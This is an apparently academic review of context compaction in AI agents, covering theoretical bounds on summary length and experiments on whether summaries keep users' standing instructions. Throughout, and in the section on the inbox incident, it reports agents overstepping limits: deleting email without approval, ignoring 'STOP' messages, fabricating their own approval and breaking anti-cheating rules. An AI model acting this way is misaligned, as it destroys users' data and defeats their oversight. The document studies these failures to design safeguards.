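If the distance δ between two sets of probabilities is the sum of their absolute differences, then ρ(V) is half the gap in value between the best and worst summaries the agent can have.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, so the highest possible total is 10. Let ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.02. This value of δ means that the predictions misplace at most one percentage point of probability. In the worst case, ρ(V) is 5 and the bound is 20 × (0.01 + 0.09) = 2. The agent could therefore lose up to a fifth of the highest possible total, almost all of it through errors in predicting the next summary.

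The bound weakens quickly as tasks become longer. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible total is 100, but the same errors give a bound of 200, which is uninformative. The bound becomes useful again if no summary leaves the agent in a much worse position than another. If the values of the summaries differ by at most 1, the bound falls to about 4. Lefebvre and Durand (2025) reach a related conclusion in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, which is that an agent planning with an inexact model of the world can get better results by looking less far ahead, especially when it observes the world only partially.

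Designers can also use the two prediction errors to train a summariser. Sinha and Mahajan report that adding them to the training objective of two learning algorithms clearly improved performance on the larger tasks in a set of grid worlds.

A bound on the average loss does little to prevent a rare disaster, such as an agent deleting a mailbox in one run out of a thousand. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) develops a version based on which outcomes are possible instead of how probable they are, and again bounds the loss in performance. This version suits a summary that must never lead to a forbidden action.

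### A summary can be enough for the reward and omit a constraint

An information state is sufficient only for a particular reward. Suppose the inbox agent earns 1 for each promotional email it deletes, and the user will not write again until the agent has finished. After compaction, its summary is "delete promotional emails; 40 left". Deleting an email earns the same reward and leads to the same next summary in run A, where the user asked the agent to wait, and in run B, where the user did not. The summary therefore has both properties of an information state, although it omits the user's instruction to wait.

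More memory would not protect the user in this case. An agent with perfect recall that maximised the same reward would also delete the emails in run A, because the reward gives it no reason to wait. The theorem guarantees that an agent using the summary can earn as much reward as one with perfect recall, so the fault is in the reward.

A modeller can correct the reward by adding a penalty, say 100 for each unapproved deletion. The reward for deleting an email is then −99 in run A and 1 in run B. No single prediction fits both, so the summary is no longer an information state, and the test correctly shows that something is missing. But someone has to choose the size of the penalty, and if it is too small, breaking the rule may still be the best strategy.

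Xu's definition requires the state to determine which actions are available, so another method is to treat deletion as unavailable until the user confirms. Two histories that permit different actions must then have different summaries, whatever the rewards are. This makes a standing constraint a limit on how the agent may do the task, rather than something to weigh against other goals. The same method works for a ban on sharing a document or spending money.

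### Correct now, wrong after an update

A summary can also answer current questions correctly but lack the information needed to update those answers later. Zhang (2026), in *Correct Now, Insufficient Later*, tested for this failure with 24 pairs of invented event logs. The two logs in each pair have the same correct answer at first, but different correct answers after the same update. For example, the current value may be X in both logs, but the previous value was A in one and B in the other. If a later event revokes X, an agent that kept only X cannot tell whether to return to A or B.

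Two models, from DeepSeek and GLM, answered questions using memories of at most 1,200 bytes. One kind of memory kept only the latest valid record for each item, while the other also kept older valid records.

| Memory and model | Correct before the update | Correct after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Latest records, DeepSeek | 96 of 96 | 32 of 96 |
| Older records too, DeepSeek | 96 of 96 | 96 of 96 |
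| Latest records, GLM | 84 of 96 | 23 of 96 |
| Older records too, GLM | 78 of 96 | 82 of 96 |

A test that asked GLM only about the present would have favoured the memory that failed much more often after an update.

Zhang also removed the markers that recorded which events had been revoked. When an old, revoked event appeared in the log again, memories without the markers accepted it as valid in all 16 tests of this kind. Similarly, an agent could search its transcript, find an instruction the user has withdrawn, and obey it. A summary may therefore need to record that an instruction no longer applies, even though the agent doesn't need to act on it.

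The study is small and its logs are artificial. The better memory also succeeded partly because of a coincidence in the names of the records. In one type of task, where an update refers to a record that had seemed irrelevant, it kept the necessary information in all 8 original cases but in only 94 of 320 versions with changed names. No short summary can keep every detail that might turn out to matter, so a designer has to decide which later questions and updates the summary must support.

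### How long a summary must be

Once the designer has chosen the questions, Tirmazi and colleagues show how to find the length of the shortest adequate summary. They compare compaction to a problem in communication complexity, the study of how much information people must exchange to compute something together. Alice knows the history and sends Bob a single message. Bob then receives a question that Alice did not know when she wrote the message, and he must answer it from the message alone.

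Alice acts as the summariser, and Bob as the model that reads the summary. Any compaction method is therefore also a communication method for Alice and Bob, and vice versa, with the same message length and the same errors. So the smallest budget at which compaction can keep its error below a given level equals the problem's one-way communication complexity at that level. Known results about communication therefore apply directly to compaction.

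Each possible history has a list of correct answers to all the questions that might arise. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, prove that if there are K different lists, an agent that may make no errors needs a summary of at least log₂ K bits, rounded up. With fewer bits, two histories with different lists would share a summary, and the agent would answer some question wrongly after one of them.

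If the summary only has to record whether the user asked the inbox agent to wait, there are two possible answers, so one bit is enough. If each of 1,000 emails may or may not be important, and somebody may later ask about any one of them, the summary needs 1,000 bits. Recording the user's instruction as well brings the total to 1,001. A length limit can force a summary to drop details about emails, but it is almost never a good reason to drop a simple standing constraint, such as the instruction to wait.

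If the summariser is given the email that the question concerns while it can still read the history, the summary needs only one bit instead of 1,000. This helps explain the advantage of harnesses that keep the transcript and select from it again for each request.

Tirmazi and colleagues note several limits to their theorem. It concerns information, not computation, so an adequate summary of the minimum length may exist even if no language model can write or read it. It also assumes that nobody chooses the question after seeing the summary, which an attacker looking for gaps might do. Finally, it covers only one compaction. Later compactions cannot restore an answer from a summary that didn't preserve it, but the theorem doesn't show how quickly errors accumulate. In Liu's experiments with chains of short notes, GPT-6.1 Sol reached its goal in 57% of the later attempts, compared with 74% for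 a single agent that kept its whole history.

### Selecting items can take more space than writing a summary

Tirmazi and colleagues prove that selecting parts of a history to keep can take more space than writing a summary freely. Suppose a history contains some subset of 1,024 possible items, each taking 10 bits to name, and the agent must later say exactly which items occurred. A written summary can use one bit per possible item, 1 if it occurred and 0 if not, for a total of 1,024 bits.

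A selection method can only keep items that are in the history. To avoid errors, it must keep a different subset for each possible history. There are as many subsets as histories, so it has to use every subset, including the full set of 1,024 items. It can keep the full set only when the history contains every item, and storing them takes 10,240 bits. In this example, selection needs log₂ n times as much space as generation for n items. Nobody yet knows how large the difference can be for other kinds of question.

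### How much error a short summary forces

Designers can usually tolerate some errors. Rate-distortion theory studies the trade-off between the size of a compressed message (the rate) and the harm done by what it loses (the distortion). Colaco and Lahjouji apply it to agent summaries, shortened prompts and the internal caches of language models alike. They derive a lower bound on the probability of a wrong answer when a summary of B bits is too small for the task:

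> error ≥ (H − B − 1) / log₂ N.

N is the number of possible answers, and H is the answer's uncertainty in bits once the question is known. Under this formula, the same compaction method can work well for the gist of a conversation and badly for exact details, because answers about details contain many more bits.

The formula is less useful for a particular design because its bound can be very loose. If the answer is one of about a million equally likely numbers, H is 20 bits and the bound for a 9-bit summary is 50%, but the true minimum for a single such question is over 99.9%. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the user asked the agent to wait, H is at most 1, so the bound is never above zero.

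Colaco and Lahjouji also call the uncertainty of the question the "precise price" of having to summarise before seeing it. Lin and colleagues' result shows that this is not true in general. If the question may concern any of eight independent yes-or-no facts, its uncertainty is 3 bits. But an error-free summary needs 8 bits if it is written before the question is seen and 1 bit if it is written afterwards, a difference of 7 bits.

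Lin and colleagues give a sharper bound for independent yes-or-no facts. If a summary has half as many bits as there are facts, answers based on it will be wrong for at least 11% of questions on average. Keeping half the facts and guessing the others would give an error rate of 25%, so a cleverer encoding could reduce errors, but not below 11%.

### Checking dependencies against an unknown list

Tirmazi and colleagues apply their theorem to an agent that scans a software project and records the outside packages it depends on. Later, a user supplies a list of packages with known security flaws and asks whether the project uses any of them. A short summary might seem sufficient because the answer is only yes or no.

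But the list could consist of any single existing package, so the summary has to determine the exact set of dependencies to answer every such question. If each package has a 64-bit name and the project uses 1,000 of them, this takes at least 54,000 bits, compared with 64,000 for storing the names in full.

Allowing errors helps less than it might seem. A Bloom filter is a compact record of a set that never misses a member but sometimes mistakes a non-member for one. It needs about 10 bits per dependency to keep the false alarm rate at 1% for each package checked. But if the user's list contains 300 packages that the project does not use, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 95%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 18 bits per dependency.

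That is still only a third of the space exact storage requires. A summary needs nearly as much space as exact storage if the list may be as long as the catalogue of all possible packages, as Tirmazi and colleagues assume in their worst case. With lists of a few hundred packages and a small tolerance for false alarms, compression saves a lot of space. An agent can often avoid the problem by rereading the project's dependency file.

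### A test on 15,000 web addresses

Set-membership questions are a good test of a real summariser because the best possible performance is known. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service, running Claude Opus 4.8, a conversation containing 15,000 web addresses, which took up about 500,000 tokens. They told the model that the summary would be used only to answer whether a given address was in the set, and let it choose the representation. They asked 200 such questions, half of them about addresses in the set, and repeated the experiment with three random samples.

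| What the answers came from | Error rate |
|---|---|
| The service's summary, three runs | 0.505, 0.535 and 0.555 |
| Random guessing | 0.5 |
| A Bloom filter of the same size (calculated) | about a third |
| All 15,000 addresses in the context | 0.02 |

The low error rate with the full context shows that the model could answer the questions, so the errors after compaction came from lost information. The summaries described general features of the set, such as its many fake payment pages and many addresses about Canada. In one run, the model then answered no to nearly every question and missed 97% of the addresses in the set. In another, it missed 63% of them and wrongly accepted 48% of the addresses outside the set.

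The summaries were about 14,000 bits long, or less than one bit per address, whereas the addresses themselves took about 7.3 million bits. The service was short of space partly because the model wrote so little. The model also used its space badly, since a Bloom filter would have done better with the same number of bits.

Tirmazi and colleagues present this as a snapshot of one service, one model and one kind of question, and say that other services, models or prompts may do better. Opus 4.8 is no longer Anthropic's newest model. A list of arbitrary addresses is unusually hard to summarise, so the result does not predict how often a summary of an ordinary task will lose something important. A tool outside the model could easily read a Bloom filter, but it is still unclear whether a language model could reliably read one placed in its context.

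### What a summary stores and what the agent uses

Tirmazi and colleagues could separate lost information from poor reading because the model did so well with the full set. Lin and colleagues make the same separation exact by measuring memory in terms of avoided losses. Their example involves three linked projects:

- Quince is a piece of software that may or may not be finished.
- Rue is an audit whose receipt may or may not be valid.
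- Verbena is a joint release that can go ahead only if Quince is finished and Rue's receipt is valid.

The first two facts are independent, and each is true with probability 1/2. The agent has to judge the status of all three projects. A mistake about Quince or Rue adds 1/4 to the agent's loss, and a mistake about Verbena adds 1/2. The risk is the expected loss.

Without any history, the agent is wrong about Quince half the time and about Rue half the time. Its best judgement about Verbena is that the release cannot go ahead, which is wrong a quarter of the time. The risk is 1/8 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 3/8.

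If the summary records only whether Quince is finished, the agent is never wrong about Quince but is wrong about Rue half the time. When Quince is unfinished, the agent knows that the release must wait. When Quince is finished, it has to guess, so overall it is wrong about Verbena a quarter of the time. The risk is 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4.

**With the full history,** the risk is 0.

The history is therefore worth 3/8. The summary is worth 1/8, so relying on it instead of the history loses 1/4. These figures assume that the agent makes the best use of the information it has. Another agent might judge correctly when it has both facts, but otherwise assume that Quince is unfinished, the receipt is invalid and the release must wait. That agent ignores the summary's information about Quince, so its risk stays at 3/8.

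| What the agent has | Lowest possible risk | This agent's risk | Value stored | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3/8 | 3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Summary about Quince only | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Full history | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

A better reader could gain 1/8 from the same summary, but no reader could gain the remaining 1/4 without the receipt. A developer who tested only this agent would wrongly conclude that the summary was worthless. To tell the two kinds of loss apart, the developer can give the summary to several models. If any of them does well, the summary contains the information. If all fail, either the information is missing or none of them can use it, and the developer has to inspect the summary itself.

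Lin and colleagues also tested memory in practice, using 3,075 questions about long conversations from three public benchmarks. A model wrote a summary of at most 4,096 bytes before seeing the questions, and a search tool could retrieve up to 4,096 bytes of the original text for each question. On the benchmark LongMemEval-S, DeepSeek Flash scored 0.388 with the summary alone, 0.598 with the summary and search results, and 0.668 with the full history.

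On another benchmark, LoCoMo, the same model scored 0.552 with the summary and search results but 0.535 with the full history. An ideal reader could not do worse with the full history, which contains everything in the shorter input. The difference comes from trick questions that the conversation doesn't answer, since the model did slightly better on answerable questions with the full history. The instructions also affected the comparison, even with the same evidence. Scores were 0.090 lower with the full history than with the search results alone under one set of instructions, and 0.011 higher under another. Both models in the study were small, so these scores don't show what the strongest models can do with the same memory.

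### Paying to recover what a summary lost

Retrieval can restore the value that a summary lost, but it carries a penalty, and facts in the summary can help an agent decide what to look up. In the three-project example, suppose the penalty for reading Rue's receipt from the archive is 1/4, in the same units as the mistakes. If Quince is unfinished, the release must wait anyway, so the receipt prevents an expected loss of only 1/8 and is not worth reading. If Quince is finished, the receipt also settles whether to release, and it prevents an expected loss of 3/8. The agent should therefore read the receipt only when its summary lists Quince as finished.

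A summary can be valuable even if it contains no information about the answer. In another of Lin and colleagues' examples, an archive has four addresses, each holding an independent yes-or-no fact, and the agent will need one of these facts. A note giving the right address doesn't make "yes" or "no" more likely. But if the agent can read only one address, the note reduces its risk of error from 3/8 to 0. If it can read as many as it likes, the note reduces the average number of reads from 2.5 to 1.

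For the inbox agent, the line "the user's conditions are in message 1" could serve the same purpose. From it, the agent can learn that conditions exist and where to find them, but not whether to wait. The line helps only if the harness has kept message 1 and the agent reads it before deleting anything.

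## Testing for lost instructions and repairing the loss

In February 2026, an AI agent deleted a user's email after she had told it to wait for her approval. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on her own computer. She asked it to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Similar requests had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent started deleting old mail and continued after she wrote "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW". She had to run to the computer to stop it because she could not do so from her phone.

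Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026) reports in *Fortune* that the agent deleted the entire inbox. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes a message to Yue in which the agent mentions hundreds of emails, some of them archived.

Yue's explanation, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), is that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction". She was not certain of this. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one.

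When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This is weak evidence against her explanation, because her question repeated the rule. A better objection is that losing the rule does not explain why the agent ignored new orders to stop, unless those messages reached the model too late. To confirm her explanation, somebody would have to read the summary the agent was working from, then rerun the session with the rule put back.

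### The inbox experiment

Wang and colleagues built a repeatable version of the incident. Their agent had to review 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and suggest deletions without acting until told to. It ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The harness compacted the agent's context once, at 100,000 tokens, using the same summarising prompt as OpenClaw. They ran the task up to compaction 20 times, then continued from each summary in five separate sessions, for 100 sessions in total. Each of the five sessions continued with a different message, such as "Keep going", and none of the messages authorised a deletion.

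In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction, but it deleted email without approval in 30 sessions afterwards. When the first message after compaction also restated the instruction, that number fell to 13.

The summary still contained the instruction in 25 of the sessions, and the agent deleted email in 2 of them (8%). The other 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions were ones where the instruction had been lost, which is 37% of such sessions. Losing the instruction made a deletion much more likely, but most sessions without it still had no deletions.

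The agent sometimes disobeyed the instruction even when it was in the context. In one of the 13 failures after the instruction was restated, the agent wrote its own approval-like statement and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool in the same step. The percentages are less precise than they would be with 100 independent sessions, because each summary was used five times.

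### Measuring retention and compliance separately

Wang and colleagues then tested 15 standing constraints of five types, such as "don't send any messages or emails on my behalf". They inserted each one into 50 long histories of ordinary chat, 50 of tool use and 50 of online research. This gives 750 cases for each kind of history for most compaction methods.

They measured retention, the share of constraints that a reader could still recover from the compacted context. A language model judged retention, and its verdicts matched a human's on all 50 cases both examined. They also measured compliance, the share of cases in which a model given the compacted context picks the response that obeys the constraint over one that breaks it.

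A model can obey a constraint by luck, so raw compliance is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues correct for this with a measure they call effective retention:

> (compliance after compaction − compliance with no constraint) / (compliance with the constraint restated at the end − compliance with no constraint).

Effective retention is 0 if the constraint has no influence after compaction and 1 if it has as much influence as a fresh reminder. For example, when gpt-oss-120b summarised the tool-use histories with OpenClaw's prompt, compliance was 60.7%, compared with 46.1% with no constraint and 98.4% with a reminder. Effective retention was therefore about 28%, while retention in the same cases was 36.3%.

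With the full, uncompacted history, compliance was 65.1%, or about 36% on the same scale. Much of the failure in this test therefore came from the length of the history. Switching off compaction alone would achieve only a small part of what a reminder does.

On average, the summaries and other compacted contexts retained 17% of the constraints. That figure matches the plain average of 24 results, which range from 0% to 98%. Two of the eight methods do not write summaries. One keeps the last five turns, the other deletes individual tokens, and both retained almost none of the constraints. The open-weight models that wrote summaries averaged about 9%. GPT-5.4-mini averaged about 50%, but it was tested on longer histories and fewer cases. The 17% is therefore a poor estimate of how much any particular agent retains.

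Several features of the history and the instruction affected retention:

- **Length.** Retention reached about 90% for tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens and fell as the histories grew to 100,000. The summaries barely grew with them. One summariser wrote 533 tokens on average for the short histories and 631 for the long ones.
- **Position.** With the same summariser, retention was 36% for a constraint in the first user message, 57% in the middle and 80% in the last. Halving the history raised the first figure to 59% but left the last almost unchanged. Wang and colleagues conclude that what matters is the distance from the constraint to the request for a summary, which comes at the end.
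- **Wording.** Adding "This is an important constraint" raised retention from 24% to 38%, and "For the rest of this session" raised it to 36%. Using both gave 37%.
- **Repetition.** Stating a constraint up to ten times helped considerably, but the benefit levelled off at around 30.

An instruction is therefore most likely to be lost when it is given only once, at the start of a long task, which is when users normally give one.

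### Why real coding sessions look better

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (October 2026) reports a more encouraging figure. It extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction in 44 real sessions with a coding agent, and found that the next summary kept 81% of them. Summaries dropped 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

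The mix of constraints explains part of the gap between 81% and 17%. Over a third of the constraints in the coding sessions were requirements for the product, which Wang and colleagues would count as part of the task. Leaving these out lowers the share of constraints kept from 81% to about 74%, so most of the gap must have other causes.

The summariser probably matters more. The same study gave several models the same harness, the same summarising prompt and a programming task with three rules against cheating. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 of the three rules, and those by Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51. The real sessions came from Claude Code, whereas Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller open-weight models.

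The contexts differed too. Wang and colleagues built each chat history by joining about 128 separate conversations, and the constraint usually appeared once and was unrelated to what followed. In real work, an instruction tends to concern the task at hand, and the agent may repeat it while working. Wang and colleagues' summaries were also only about 1/182 of the original length. *Facts as First-Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) placed 20 project constraints in a conversation and compressed it less. The first summary was nine times shorter than the original and kept 91% of the constraints. After a second compaction, 62% remained. A third left the text 31 times shorter than the original, with 46% of the constraints remaining.

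The studies also used different standards. The judge of the coding sessions accepted a constraint that the summary "clearly implies", while Wang and colleagues required a stated instruction. A second, stricter judge found that 75.5% of the constraints in the coding sessions were kept.

Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software projects, and no method retained more than 28.6% of them. The use of artificial constraints therefore cannot explain the whole gap. The summariser and the degree of compression are the most likely causes, but this is an inference because no experiment has varied all these factors together.

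### Why task benchmarks miss the loss

A benchmark that scores only the finished product can miss the loss of instructions. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, raising the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens cut the average number of compactions for GPT-5.4 from 15 to 2 per run, with no clear effect on its scores. Yet across models, the summaries lacked about one of the three anti-cheating rules after the first compaction and nearly two after the tenth. The loss doesn't show up in coding benchmark scores because the goal stays fixed, the agent can reread its files, and breaking a rule doesn't necessarily lower the score.

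The researchers also rescored the runs, giving zero to any that broke a rule. The ordinary scores stayed about the same however often the harness compacted the context, but the new scores fell from 0.03 below the task average in runs without compaction to 0.28 below it in runs with 32 or more compactions. This does not prove that compaction caused the cheating, since longer runs have both more compactions and more opportunities to cheat. Of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule, 10 did so before any compaction.

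The direct evidence from these tasks is inconclusive. In the real coding sessions, agents later broke 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again (29%), compared with 26 of 137 kept ones (19%). A difference of this size could easily be due to chance. Another 24 dropped constraints never became relevant again, so losing them did no visible harm.

A test of behaviour therefore has to create a situation in which the lost rule matters. Chen (2026) did this in *Governance Decay* with seven models and nine rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Each session ended with a request that the agent could fulfil only by breaking the rule. No agent broke the rule when it was visible in the full history. After compaction, agents broke it in 30% of sessions. A separate breakdown of the compacted sessions for five of the models found that they never broke the rule when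 the summary kept it, and broke it 38% of the time when the summary did not.

### The paired-history test

These experiments suggest a procedure that developers can apply to any agent. It is an empirical version of the formal check for perfect recall, but it covers only the distinctions that matter for the task.

1. Choose pairs of histories that differ in one instruction and should lead to different actions.
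2. Compact both histories several times, with the settings the agent will have in use.
3. Check whether the summaries of one history differ from those of the other.
4. Continue from every summary with the same neutral message, and check whether the agent's actions differ.

For the inbox agent, the histories could be run A, in which the user asks it to wait, and run B, in which the user does not. The neutral message could be "keep going".

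#### Choosing the pairs

The pairs should include the instructions most at risk, which are early ones about how to work or what not to do. They should also include rules that a model would not follow without being told, because a test that used only common safety norms would make a bad summariser look safe. In Chen's experiment, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company rules, but by only 6 for common safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number.

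A developer can build a pair in two ways. One is to insert the instruction into a finished history, as Wang and colleagues did. The histories then differ only in that sentence, but the agent's later replies don't reflect it. The other is to run the agent with and without the instruction from the point where it is given. This is more realistic but needs more runs, because they will also diverge for unrelated reasons. Deleting an instruction from a real history is unreliable, because the agent may have repeated it later.

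Before compacting anything, the developer should check that the agent acts differently on the two full histories. If it does not, the test cannot detect the effect of compaction.

#### Comparing the summaries

Two summaries nearly always differ in wording, so the test should be whether a reader can tell which history a summary came from. Let d be the total variation distance between the distributions of summaries from histories A and B. It measures how well the two can be told apart, from 0 (every summary is equally likely to come from either history) to 1 (no overlap). The best possible judge, shown a summary from A or B with equal probability, guesses correctly with probability (1 + d)/2.

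If the agent acts only on the summary, its probabilities of deleting email in A and in B can differ by at most d. This puts a floor under its two kinds of error:

> P(deletes in A) + P(does not delete in B) ≥ 1 − d.

When d = 0, the two probabilities add up to at least 1, as in the original inbox example. Suppose a quarter of A's summaries contain the instruction, roughly as in Wang and colleagues' experiment, and the summaries of A and B are otherwise alike. Then d is 1/4, and the probabilities add up to at least 3/4 however good the model is. An agent that asks the user counts here as not deleting, which is only a small failure in B.

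A real judge may miss clues, so if it guesses correctly with probability g, d is at least 2g − 1 but may be larger. The judge should therefore look at the whole summary, not only search for the instruction.

*Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) describes a case where searching for one sentence would have been misleading. A coding agent had chosen a way to fix a copy-and-paste problem but had not yet built it. Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session many times from just before its first compaction, changing only how the harness compacted it. The agent carried out its plan in all 15 runs without compaction, in 12 of 35 and 13 of 35 runs with two existing methods, and in 24 of 35 runs with Woolford and Suzuki's own method.

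All three methods removed the reasoning in which the agent had stated its decision, so they would have scored equally on a search for that statement. Woolford and Suzuki's method kept all of the agent's visible messages and a short record of every tool call, and the agent could often use these to work out what it had been doing. One of the other methods produced summaries that presented the open question as settled and wrongly described the fix as impossible. This example covers one decision in one session, so it does not show how common such cases are.

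#### Interpreting the result

| Summaries | Actions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| differ | differ | the agent kept the distinction and used it |
| differ | same | the distinction survived, but the agent did not use it |
| same | same | compaction lost the distinction |
| same | differ | the agent found the instruction elsewhere, such as in a file, or the difference is chance |

The agent must also take the right action in each history. An agent that deletes in A and waits in B still distinguishes the two histories, but it does the opposite of what it should in each.

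Putting a missing instruction back into a summary shows whether its omission caused the failure. The model GLM-5.1 broke a rule in 60% of sessions when Chen removed it from the summary, and in none when Chen restored it.

Swapping the summariser shows whether to fix the summariser or the agent. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of sessions when it worked from its own summaries, and in 53% when it worked from summaries by a DeepSeek model. The lower rate came from its summaries, not from greater caution as an agent.

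The number of trials limits what a test with no failures can establish. If an agent never fails in 20 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. With no failures in 100 independent trials, the upper limit is 3%. Five continuations from each of 20 summaries do not count as 100 independent trials.

### Comparing repairs

The measured effects in the table come from different tasks and models, so they do not provide a ranking.

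| Repair | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the summariser to keep constraints (Wang and colleagues) | retention in chats rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% with another | two more sentences in the prompt |
| Keep a separate constraint list (Wang and colleagues) | the list held 90–95% of constraints; compliance rose from about 54% to 93–96% | a small extra model, taking up to 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of history |
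| Reinsert a known rule after every compaction (Chen) | violations fell from 30% to 0% | about 47 tokens per compaction |
| Restate the instruction once (Wang and colleagues) | sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13 in 100 | the user's attention |
| Store facts in a database (Zahn and Chana) | all 20 constraints available, against 46% after three compactions | about $0.002 per lookup |
| Archive the history and let the agent search it (Woolford and Suzuki) | in runs with a search tool, agents that used it kept their plan more often, though perhaps not because of it | extra calls, and the agent has to search |

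#### Keeping instructions out of the summariser's hands

After each user message, a small model checks the message for lasting instructions and adds any it finds to Wang and colleagues' constraint list. The harness attaches the list to every compacted context. The summariser never edits the list, so repeated compaction cannot degrade it.

The list was least complete for instructions about actions, the type that matters most for the inbox agent, and held 88% of them. The small model extracts instructions only from the user's messages, so it would miss a rule that appears only in a company document. As described, the list also only grows, so a developer would need a way to remove instructions that the user has withdrawn. Copying every user message word for word avoids extraction mistakes, but it takes more space and also keeps outdated instructions.

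Chen's method assumes that the harness has already identified the rule and can quote it. In a separate test, agents using the method completed 99% of the permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule appeared only in the full history, so the method did not make them too cautious. A developer can get the same protection by putting the rule in the system prompt, if the harness never compacts that prompt, but users usually cannot edit it.

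In Chen's main experiment, no agent broke a reinserted rule, although some did in a separate test when a fake operator message cancelled it. Wang and colleagues' agent still deleted email in 13 of 100 sessions after an ordinary reminder. One likely reason for the difference is that Chen's test ended with a single action, while Wang and colleagues' agent could continue for up to 800 turns after reading the reminder once. An instruction that limits a long task should probably be repeated near the end of the input on every call. Wang and colleagues' results on compliance support this, though they did not test it over a whole session.

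#### Stored facts and searchable archives

Zahn and Chana store each fact under a key made from its subject and the relation it describes. A small model turns a question into a key, and the database returns the exact entry. This is cheap compared with putting every fact into the prompt, which cost $0.57 per question with 7,000 facts. It also works no matter how often the harness compacts the conversation.

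But something has to trigger the lookup. For example, the harness can look up the rules on deletion whenever the model requests the deletion tool.

Archives have the same weakness. With Woolford and Suzuki's method, the agent searched its history in 26 of 35 runs, mostly for the exact output of earlier commands. Only 8 of its 37 searches were about the design or earlier decisions. When they removed the text that explained what was missing and how to recover it, none of the searches were about either. The agent also kept its plan somewhat less often, in 20 of 35 runs, but this difference could be due to chance.

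Saving the history to a file did not by itself raise scores in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, and one model did worse with it. RECAP avoids this problem by selecting messages from the archive without waiting for the agent to search. Yang and colleagues estimate that it cuts the delay from compacting and reloading the history by about 95% compared with Codex-style summaries, at similar task quality. Because RECAP always keeps the user's messages, it should preserve most standing constraints, but task quality alone cannot confirm this.

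#### Enforcement outside the model

A harness can also block an action regardless of what the model has forgotten. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the deletion tool worked without approval. A tool that stayed locked until the user confirmed the deletion would have prevented the deletions in all 30 sessions, and in the 13 where a reminder failed. This is inferred from how such a lock works and was not measured.

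The lock has to cover every route to the action. Yue's agent deleted email using terminal commands, so a lock on one deletion tool would not have stopped it. An account that could read mail but not delete it would have been safer. The confirmation must also come from a message that the harness recorded as the user's, because a model can write something that looks like approval.

This approach takes extra engineering and interrupts the user more often. It also suits only some constraints. A program can check whether an email is going outside the company, but it would struggle to check whether an agent has preferred primary sources or kept its changes small.

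#### Weakening the formal claim

If no repair is practical, the developer can weaken the claim that the inbox agent never deletes email without the confirmation its user asked for. The claim could cover only the time before the first compaction, or only contexts that contain the instruction word for word. The second version still requires evidence that the model follows instructions in its context. The developer could also replace "never" with a measured failure rate and describe the tests behind it. Weakening the claim adds no computation when the agent runs, but it doesn't protect the user's email.

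With a lock in place, the developer can keep the promise about deletions and drop only the claim about knowledge. The proof then holds even if the agent forgets the instruction, as long as the harness records that the user asked for confirmation, keeps that record through every compaction, and blocks every deletion until the user replies.
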